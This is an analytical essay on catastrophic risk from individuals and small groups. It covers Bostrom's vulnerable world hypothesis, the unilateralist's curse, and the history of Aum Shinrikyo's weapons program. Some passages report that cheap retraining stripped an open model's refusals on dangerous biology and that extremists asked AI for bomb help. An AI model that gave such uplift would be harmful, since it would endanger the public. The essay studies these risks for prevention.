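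Bostrom's example of a black ball is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed physics departments, but students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method for themselves. Keeping such a secret is a weakest-link problem, since one leak is enough to expose it. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries,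 with constant surveillance and execution for those who kept them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, because in the pessimistic one law and order collapse.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

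1. States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from committing crimes, even crimes that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

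Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half and stays that low for over a decade. This might not amount to ruin, since a civilization could in principle recover from it.

Bostrom then varies how easy the weapon is to make. In the "moderately easy nukes" case, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a vulnerable world, even though well-funded terrorists would become far more dangerous. In the "moderately easy bio-doom" case, the same team also needs a year, but a single use of its weapon can kill billions. Bostrom expects this would probably destroy civilization within a few years. The biological case follows the ruin formula because one successful attack can devastate civilization, while his original "easy nukes"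 case is closer to the additive arithmetic because the same devastation takes hundreds of attackers who each destroy a city.

In both cases, the danger comes from the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the people who have the means. Bostrom writes that the existence of enough attackers "almost follows from the law of large numbers", given a small but appreciable chance that a randomly chosen person would want to attack. The argument depends on whether that chance is large enough relative to the number of people who have the means. If one person in a million is willing and 1,000 people have the means, the chance that anybody is in both groups is about 0.1%. If ten million have the means, the expected overlap is ten people, and at least one is almost certain.

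This calculation treats motive and means as unrelated, which they probably aren't. Years of scientific training may put off people who are impulsive or badly disturbed, and give those who finish more to lose, which would make the overlap smaller. But some people may acquire the skills because they want to destroy. When a method becomes easier, more people can use it, and more of those with some inclination to use it will bother. If ten times as many people are able and each is ten times as likely to try, there will be a hundred times as many attempts.

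Some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes don't require anyone with unusual motives. Two rival states might each see an advantage in striking first, billions of people might each do a little damage to the climate for ordinary reasons, or a technology could turn out to be catastrophic by accident. These cases are reasons to worry about dangerous technology in general, but they give less support to the idea that a few harmful individuals are the main problem.

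Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The thought experiment shows that physics could have made mass destruction easier, but it can't show whether any black balls remain, or how many.

### How AI could speed up the discovery of recipes for ruin

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies Bostrom's hypothesis to superintelligent systems that can also act in the physical world. Nielsen is more concerned with the power these systems would give people than with whether they might escape human control, which is the subject of much of the debate. The systems might quickly uncover recipes for ruin that people would otherwise take centuries to find, or never find.

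A discovery can enable harm even when the person who makes it intends none, because so much knowledge is dual-use. Nielsen's example is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An AI that is good at finding useful truths will also find related dangerous ones, even if it faithfully serves a well-meaning scientist. Someone else can then use them to cause harm.

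Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that this can last. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share. Armies and some open-source groups will draw the line in different places from consumer companies, and they can reuse much of the work that went into safer systems. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an open model to give far more help with dangerous biology.

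Nielsen's most contentious claim is that alignment research can make matters worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment research. It made ChatGPT polite and useful enough to become hugely popular, which helped start a race among companies to build stronger systems. In his view, alignment makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities, without doing anything about the recipes. The example shows that an alignment method can have this effect, but not how much later the race would have started without it, and the case against alignment research depends heavily on that delay.

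Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies deal with problems as they arise. They repaired the damage to the ozone layer through a treaty and have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and in future they will have advanced AI to help them. In support of this reply, he adds that anyone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power would have predicted widespread destruction, but better laws and institutions prevented it. Nielsen agrees that this approach will work well in the short term, but he fears that AI will advance faster than institutions can adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a rapid burst of AI-driven technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, although technology can also protect against such risks.

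Much therefore depends on whether people discover the attacks or the defenses first. An attack does little damage if protection against it is already widespread, and an AI that speeds up all of science makes both arrive sooner. Nielsen's argument gives good reason to think that dangerous discoveries will come sooner, but much less reason to think they will come before the defenses. He admits that the debate is still at the stage of toy models, as arguments about climate change were in the early twentieth century.

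### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Even if a recipe for ruin exists, people will differ in their ability to follow it. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater biological threat comes from the many people with few resources or from the handful of powerful actors, such as governments. In their model, an actor who intends harm must complete a chain of independent steps to cause a biological event. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest actors to close to one for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

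Their main result is that if an attack occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as attacks require fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

As an invented example, suppose a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, while ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. If they all attempt a chain of eight steps, the weak actors produce 0.01 successes on average and the strong actors produce 4.3. With five steps, the weak actors produce ten successes and the strong actors about six. Removing a step multiplies the weak actors' successes by ten but increases the strong actors' successes by only about 11%. An AI that made every step easier for beginners would have much the same effect as removing some of them.

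When the steps differ in difficulty, *Who Should We Fear More* finds that the hardest one limits actors most. If weak actors each have a one-in-a-million chance at one step, a million of them will average one success, even if help makes every other step certain. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* expects AI to shorten design work quickly, but physics and the supply of material set limits that better software can't remove.

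Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has a step of this kind, tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than those before it. He says this step requires data from the outside world that is slow and expensive to collect, and that neither better laboratory methods nor AI can replace it. He concludes that only well-funded actors who deliberately set out to cause harm could create a new biological threat with global consequences, not lone attackers or careless scientists. If he is right, governments should look for the large programs such work would need, and worry less about restricting access for everyone.

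Montague presents this as a challenge to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors account for most of the danger. Their main result is close to the reverse, and their model already allows for one step that limits everybody. The disagreement is about whether falling barriers will let weak actors catch up with stronger ones. Nelson has continued to warn against neglecting the stronger ones. In an article quoted in almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, write that the focus on lone terrorists leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

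Montague bases his estimate of the difficulty on general reasoning about how living things behave outside the laboratory, and he says empirical data are lacking. If he is right, far fewer people than Sotos's 180,000 could cause a biological catastrophe, and giving individuals better tools adds little to the risk. But people can avoid difficult steps by stealing the results of others' work. Spies in the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union a year or two of work on its first atomic bomb, and someone who stole a finished weapon could skip nearly all the steps.

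## Why would someone who means well cause great harm?

People who mean well can do great harm because their values favor destruction, or because they misjudge what their actions will do. The best-known example of the first kind began as a philosophical objection to a moral theory.

### The benevolent world-exploder

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. Negative utilitarianism is the view that minimizing suffering is the only moral duty. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive is bound to suffer somewhat before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and if negative utilitarianism is true, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought using it would obviously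 be wicked, and he found the theory unconvincing wherever killing was concerned.

Popper also held that people should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and a "benevolent world-exploder" would presumably violate both principles. Smart replied that the case against tyranny rests on its results, since even a kindly tyranny leads to misery in the long run. That objection doesn't apply to the world-exploder, because no one would be left to suffer. Many everyday reasons against violence, such as reprisals, lost trust and bad precedents, don't apply either, because they also depend on people surviving.

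Many philosophers who use this objection prefer traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that their theory has a parallel problem. It implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone and replace them with new beings whose total well-being would be slightly higher, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than Smart's case, because killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, while creating extra happiness seems a poor reason to kill. Smart was still right that traditional utilitarianism does better when nobody replaces the dead, because it counts the happiness they lose.

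Knutsson concludes only that the objection gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other. That may help negative utilitarians in a debate, but it won't reassure anyone worried about well-meaning destroyers, because it means that more than one moral theory could lead to mass killing. Johan Gustafsson disputes the comparison with new counterexamples that he thinks affect only the negative theory, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that these have counterparts for the other theory too. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) instead revises negative utilitarianism to be based on needs, so that it no longer requires ending all sentient life.

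Another reply is that killing everyone would probably be a mistake even by the negative utilitarian's own standards. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer, with nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Knutsson also points out that people with unusual goals have strong practical reasons to compromise with everyone else. He thinks traditional utilitarians can make similar replies, so these considerations don't favor either theory.

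Some utilitarians add that people get better results by following firm moral rules than by calculating what to do in each case. Knutsson rejects this as a defense of either theory, because killing everyone would still be right whenever it had the best results. Firm rules are more useful as a practical safeguard, because a person with a firm rule against killing will refuse even when they cannot find the flaw in an argument for it.

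### Aum Shinrikyo and the Palm Springs bombing

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo taught that killing could benefit the victim. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, adapted a Buddhist idea about guiding a dying person's consciousness toward a better rebirth, telling followers that a spiritually advanced person could help someone by killing them before they built up more bad karma. The philosopher Émile P. Torres recounts in *Agential Risks* (2016) that the group also expected a third world war that only its members and people "with great karma" would survive. In 1995 members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and injuring many more.

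The doctrine gave followers who saw themselves as compassionate a reason to take part in murder. But it also suited a leader who had enemies, so it is weak evidence that Asahara himself acted out of concern for anyone.

On May 17, 2025, a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and badly damaged the building, though the embryos stored there survived. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to his belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist.

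Antinatalism, pro-mortalism and efilism sound similar but imply very different actions. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) explains that antinatalists think having children is wrong because it adds to suffering. Pro-mortalists think ceasing to exist is desirable, but they oppose harming others. Efilists, whose name comes from "life" spelled backward, think exterminating all conscious beings would be good. The bomber called himself a pro-mortalist, but his hope of ridding the planet of "the disease of life" was efilist.

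Nobody had previously linked efilism to an attack of this kind. Its main Reddit forum had over 12,000 members when Reddit closed it hours after the bombing, according to The Independent. So the belief seldom leads to violence. Still, one attacker in 12,000 is more than 80 times the rate of one in a million, and the calculated chance of ruin is very sensitive to such differences. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, since some forum members disagree with its ideas and many believers never join.

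It is also unclear how much the bomber acted out of concern for others. In a recording quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he said "I'm angry that I exist", which sounds more like a personal grievance. Lawfare groups the bombing with other "nihilistic" attacks, in which people use violence to affirm that existence is futile and cruel. His moral theory gave him a target and a justification, but he may have wanted to die and to hurt people for other reasons.

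### Who might want humanity gone

Torres asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone had one. A person who wanted human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everybody else to die too. This excludes most governments and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. Torres sorts the remaining threats, including those who might wreck civilization without ending the species, into five types:

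- superintelligent AI systems
- people with idiosyncratic motives, such as the teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999
- ecoterrorists
- religious terrorists, especially those who expect an apocalypse
- rogue states

Aum belongs with the religious terrorists, but the Palm Springs bomber doesn't clearly fit any category. He took his motive from an online movement, so it was not purely idiosyncratic. He somewhat resembles James Lee, one of Torres's ecoterrorists, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in 2010 and demanded that people stop having babies. But Lee objected to children because they would pollute the planet, whereas the bomber thought life was bad for those who live it. Torres wrote in 2016 that no notable group had wanted both its own death and everyone else's. Efilists accept both as an ideal, though most don't act on it.

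The typology does not separate people who mean well from people who don't. An ecoterrorist may care deeply about other species, and a school shooter may want only revenge. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) later added a classification by goal: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war or causing extinction. This makes the bomber easier to classify, since he wanted extinction, while Aum hoped to set off a war.

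Torres also thinks that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would on purpose. Most of the examples are mishaps, such as a dangerous germ escaping from a laboratory. But people can also do harm by carrying out a plan exactly as they intended, if they were wrong to think it was a good idea.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories could each release mosquitoes whose altered genes would spread through the wild population. All five want what is best for everyone, but they disagree about whether the release would do more good than harm. Any one of them can release the mosquitoes, so the most optimistic laboratory effectively decides for them all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning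 bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

In their model, an act has a true value *V*\*, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each of *N* agents estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. One agent refrains with probability *F*(−*V*\*), so the probability that at least one of them acts is

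1 − *F*(−*V*\*)*ᴺ*.

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and agents' errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts only if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is 58% with five agents and 82% with ten. None of them is malicious, and their estimates are unbiased, since each agent is as likely to underestimate the act's value as to overestimate it.

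The ruin formula also applies here, with honest mistakes in place of bad intentions. More harmful acts are easier to recognize, but a large enough group cancels that advantage. If an act's true value is −3, a single agent makes the mistake only about once in 740 tries, but there is a 74% chance that at least one of 1,000 agents will make it. As with accidents, the asymmetry argument doesn't need premise 2 here.

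Like the ruin formula, the calculation assumes independence. If everyone relied on the same flawed study and made the same error, the chance in the original example would stay at 16% no matter how many agents there were. Real cases probably fall between full independence and identical errors.

One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. He expected them to do little harm and to provide "a touch of home" as well as some hunting. Many other people could have brought in rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin is an imperfect example of someone acting for the common good, because he was partly pleasing himself, but his mistake fits the model.

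### When to defer to others

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. They suggest several ways to follow it.

The agents could share their evidence and discuss it. This often helps, but they may still disagree afterwards, and open discussion is risky when the dangerous act is releasing information.

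Agents who cannot talk to one another can adjust their own estimates by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because their own decision makes a difference only in that case. The paper calculates how cautious this should make them when the true values of possible acts also follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1. For the act worth −1, using that threshold cuts the chance that any of the four goes ahead from 50% to 9%.

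People can also keep their own opinion but let someone else decide, such as a legal authority or a majority of those able to act. With five agents and an act worth −1, a majority votes for it only 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one agent does it when each decides alone. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until attendees at a 1975 conference agreed on safety guidelines.

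Such deference also blocks good acts. For an act worth +1, the stricter threshold for four agents lowers the chance that anyone acts from over 99.9% to 94%. The loss is small because three others might still go ahead. If only one person can act but wrongly believes that three others can too, the chance falls from 84% to 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that societies already discourage independent action far too much. Its author thinks well-meaning people play at most a minor part in dangerous areas such as weapons technology, where the risks are widely understood.

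Some of these examples don't count against the model, because it assumes that everyone wants the common good and differs only in judgment. The slaveholders who opposed Tubman and the Nazis who would have stopped Schindler had terrible aims, so their disagreement was not evidence that rescuing people was a mistake. Semmelweis is a better example, because many of the doctors who rejected his advice to wash their hands wanted their patients to live. But handwashing was easy to try and to stop. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the independent acts that turned out well more readily than the failures. They argue that even if such acts have done more good than harm overall, this may be because other pressures toward obedience were holding people back.

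In most fields, other people can catch a mistake before it does much damage. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to detect such problems. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated activities and disasters too rare for institutions to have learned from. That seems right, and it makes the case for deference strongest where one person's error could cause ruin.

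### Would ordinary values become dangerous too?

Better judgment would not help if people's values became dangerous once they had enough power. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether this is true of humans as well as AI. He starts with a standard thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone to use their atoms. A utilitarian with the same power would have a similar reason to kill, because human bodies are a very inefficient way of turning matter into pleasure. People might also come to want very different things from one another if they thought more about their values. If having different values is enough to make an AI untrustworthy with great power, it seems to make other people untrustworthy with it too.

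Carlsmith hopes that humans would not behave this way, and he thinks an important part of human ethics points against it. He calls this part "niceness", meaning treating what others want as a reason in itself. If people don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, even if killing them would serve some other goal. He doesn't think people should give equal weight to every preference, partly because some people are sadists.

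Carlsmith also defends boundaries, such as property and control over one's own body, within which people may live as they like. He imagines a law-abiding group of humans who spend their money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. Their neighbors may think this is silly but have no right to stop it. If the group peacefully came to control most of the future's resources and used them for paperclips, he would consider it a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from murder or conquest. On this view, people can live together without agreeing on what is valuable, provided they respect one another's boundaries.

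The world-exploder cares about everyone's suffering but does not respect their wish to go on living. Respect for boundaries also helps explain why unusual values need not be destructive. For example, an antinatalist harms nobody by having no children and trying to persuade others to have none.

The principle of respecting boundaries has exceptions. Carlsmith agrees that a parent may not torture a child at home and that outsiders may cross a border to stop genocide. The Palm Springs bomber complained that nobody had obtained his consent before bringing him into existence, so he too could claim to be responding to a violation. Most people will find that claim absurd, but the principle alone does not settle which violations justify force. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is hard to decide, and that liberal societies will need power to defend themselves against people who reject their rules.

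### Whether good intentions make people less dangerous

Well-meaning people who have a fact wrong are probably easier to persuade than people who want revenge, because they care more about the evidence. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and at first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany would build one first. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

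Persuasion is harder when the disagreement is about values. A negative utilitarian might accept that killing everyone could lead to more suffering, but according to Pozzoli, the bomber had already raised and rejected counterarguments to his beliefs in his recording, and he called his opponents irrational or stupid. The principle of conformity probably wouldn't have stopped him either, since someone who believes that only a few people can see the truth will expect to be outvoted.

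Punishment does less to deter people who are willing to die, whether they mean well or, like the Columbine attackers, do not. But someone who sincerely wants to reduce suffering through extinction has a reason to care whether the plan will work. A failed attempt would leave injured and grieving survivors, which is worse by that person's own standards than doing nothing. Defenses that make failure likely may therefore discourage such people even when the threat of prison does not. Those defenses would do little to discourage someone who mainly wants attention or wants to hurt people.

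Good intentions can also make a dangerous person harder to notice. Scientific training may put off impulsive people, but it gives a patient, considerate person no reason to drop out. Torres cites a finding that well-educated men who were good with technology were the largest group in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement. Most environmental movements have been peaceful, though, so education and concern for nature are poor warning signs.

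A moral cause can attract strangers who would not join a private grudge. The Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber wanted to spread his beliefs, and his website included a reading list and answers to likely questions. He met his alleged accomplice in antinatalist forums, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). A prosecutor alleged that the second man had tried to recruit others online, according to NBC Palm Springs' *New Details Emerge About Second Suspect in Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025).

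Hateful movements recruit successfully too, so these cases are not evidence that people with a moral message recruit better. Recruiting for a moral cause also brings in people who share the concern but reject violence, and any of them might report a plan to the police.

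## What have people who wanted mass destruction managed to do?

Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest biological weapons program of any private group on record. It had money, scientists and thousands of members. Its doctrine presented murder as a kindness to the victim, and its leader came to want the end of the world. But over about five years, its chemical and biological weapons killed fewer people than the Virginia Tech gunman killed in one morning.

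### What Aum had and what it did

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in Japan alone by 1995. By then it controlled about two dozen properties there and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It bought assault rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its head of biology had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

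Aum's aims changed as it grew. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could prevent, then one that only they would survive. In 1990 the group spent millions of dollars running for parliament and won hardly any votes. After that, Asahara set out to cause the apocalypse. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, write that Aum sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, which is hard to reconcile with his prophecy that his followers would survive. Either way, he wanted to kill far more people than any private group ever has.

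Between 1990 and 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone can tell, they harmed no one, and even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. The group was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). An estimated 6,000 people sought medical attention after the subway attack, according to a US State Department figure cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*.

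### Why the results were so small

The best evidence on the program comes from people who ran it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig led the project.

Part of the explanation is skill. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The group's head of biology had expertise in viruses rather than bacteria. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, thinks the group probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism, and that several later obstacles would have stopped it anyway.

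The cult was also badly run. Its members looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and earthquake machines, and several of them traveled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames the cult's engineering failures on unchecked fantasy, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Secrecy limited the real work to about a dozen people, and CNAS reports that these leaders often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

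Fear of the police also held the group back. Danzig's team called Japanese law enforcement "remarkably lax", yet when officers arrested three of the group's leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the group expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know existed.

Bleek finds Aum's failure with biological weapons both reassuring and worrying, because much of it was due to bungling and another group might bungle less. The failure also didn't discourage Aum. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into a dead end, and he turned to chemistry. An AI model could in principle have supplied some of what the cult lacked. It could have taught a virologist the parts of bacteriology that can be learned from text, and Asahara could have used it to check his subordinates' boasts. But it would not have given anyone practical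 laboratory skill or made Asahara stick to a plan.

### People who already held many lives

Several people acting alone have killed more than Aum did, without a weapons program. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns. His manifesto advocated biological weapons, but as Bleek notes, no evidence has emerged that he had any. In 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice by driving a truck into a crowd. In 2003 an arsonist set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died, most of them on a second train that pulled in alongside.

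The Germanwings co-pilot belongs in this group. He needed no weapon to kill 149 other people, because he was already flying their plane. Pilots go through years of training and regular medical checks, but these did not screen him out. He had hidden from his employer that doctors considered him unfit to work. His case is a reason not to rely too much on long training to filter out unstable people.

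The 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001 had an organization behind them and killed nearly 3,000 people. That is a little over 150 per hijacker, about as many as the co-pilot killed. In all these cases, other people had built the thing that did most of the killing or had gathered the victims in one place. Lone attackers' death tolls seem to depend less on what they know than on what they can get control of, and so far the limit for one person has been roughly the number of people aboard a plane or train.

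### Is the shortage one of motive or of means?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others hold that very few people combine the wish for mass destruction with the skill and persistence it takes. almauroni asks why an angry loner would bother with a pathogen when he could buy a rifle and attack a shopping mall, and challenges those who worry about apocalyptic groups to name one that exists today. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, fit this view. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an expert anthrax researcher with ready access to the pathogen, and someone with his skill and access who wanted to kill thousands could presumably have attempted a larger attack.

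The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that weapons work depends on unwritten know-how and on organization. A scientist learns by practice, for example, how hard to press when crushing cells, and a team has to stay together long enough to pass such skills on. Her argument differs from Pinker's. She agrees that a lack of means holds people back, but the means she describes don't spread when information does. If she is right, premise 3 is much weaker than the amount of biology information online suggests.

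The opposing view is that some people have long wanted mass destruction but lacked the means to cause it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list groups besides Aum that wanted to kill most or all of humanity, such as R.I.S.E., which hoped to protect nature by doing so, and say that private groups have so far lacked the capability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a database of 581 attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 263 of them successful. Most of these people probably had smaller aims than Aum's. Righetti also reports the objection that many claims about unwritten know-how rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since.

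Righetti tried to quantify both motive and means for one scenario, in which a lone attacker makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He estimates that each year about 0.3 per million people with laboratory doctorates in biology would attempt it, and 0.03 per million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Each figure could be ten times too high or too low. He based them partly on comparisons with other rare violence. Americans have made about 32 publicly listed attempts to assassinate a president in 400 million person-years, or 0.08 per million per year. He thinks attempts to start an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than that, and rarer than mass shootings and pilot suicides, but he worries that the records miss many attempts. Overall, he estimates a 1% chance per year that someone capable tries.

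At that rate, there is a 74% chance of no attempt in 30 years, so the absence of such attacks fits both readings.

We can learn a little more from people who already have the skill. Righetti estimates that around 33,000 biologists could make a virus in a laboratory today. If none of them has tried to start an epidemic in the past ten years, that is 330,000 person-years without an attempt, so the annual rate is unlikely to be much above one in 100,000. But this record can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, and the dispute is over rates in that range. If 100 million people had the same ability, one in a million would mean 100 attempts a year, and one in a billion would mean one every ten years.

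Better records of failed and abandoned plots would help show whether attacks are limited by means or by motive. If many people start and give up because the work is too hard, the limit is means, and easier methods will bring more attacks. If almost nobody starts, the limit is motive. Public records of such plots are poor. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some of the experts he interviewed felt sure that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Police and intelligence agencies probably know more than researchers do.

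Another test is whether groups do more harm when a method becomes easier. Some groups are already using AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters, mostly for propaganda, and that members have asked AI for help with bombs. It also cites a study that found Boko Haram, a Nigerian extremist group, using AI to plan attacks. If these groups' attacks become more frequent or more deadly than those of groups without the tools, lack of means was holding them back. The test is less useful for people with apocalyptic aims because there are so few of them.

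### How far can casualty statistics reach?

Most biological attacks kill nobody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review that found 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which killed one person in total, and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. But deaths from terrorism and war have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for most of the total. The attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, caused most American deaths from terrorism.

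Researchers often describe these deaths with a power law, under which every tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie take that factor to be about three. The chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is then

1/√*x*.

Attacks that kill more than 1,000 people are about 30 times rarer than attacks that kill one person. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion is about 1 in 71,000. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, the estimated yearly extinction risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, gives 0.5 in a million.

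They call this model naive and ask readers to treat the results as rough guesses, which is fair, because the extrapolation is very fragile. The largest attack in the data led about 6,000 people to seek medical help, and the model extrapolates to five billion, nearly a million times as many. Changing the power of *x* from 0.5 (the square root) to 0.6 would divide the estimate by about nine, and changing it to 0.4 would multiply it by about nine.

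The inputs have problems too. The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents did. If only deadly attacks count, the rate is closer to one every 40 years, and the risk falls by a factor of about 40. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite Aum's attack as having more than 1,000 casualties, which is true only if the injured are included, but they then use the same curve to predict deaths.

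The largest attacks would work differently from the ones in the data. Nerve gas stops killing when it disperses, while a contagious disease can keep spreading, so one curve may not fit both. If one does, the average number of deaths per attack depends almost entirely on the maximum assumed, which records of past attacks can't establish. The formula gives an average of 62 deaths if the maximum is 1,000, and about 141,000 if it is five billion.

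The terrorism estimate could also be too low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their models omit what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. An informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. Averaged over the years to 2100, that is about 150 times the annual terrorism estimate. But the survey was subjective and its respondents had no training in forecasting, so its estimate is no more reliable. The record supports the claim that rare disasters matter more than typical attacks, but not any particular probability of ruin.

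### Deaths in war and the offense-defense balance

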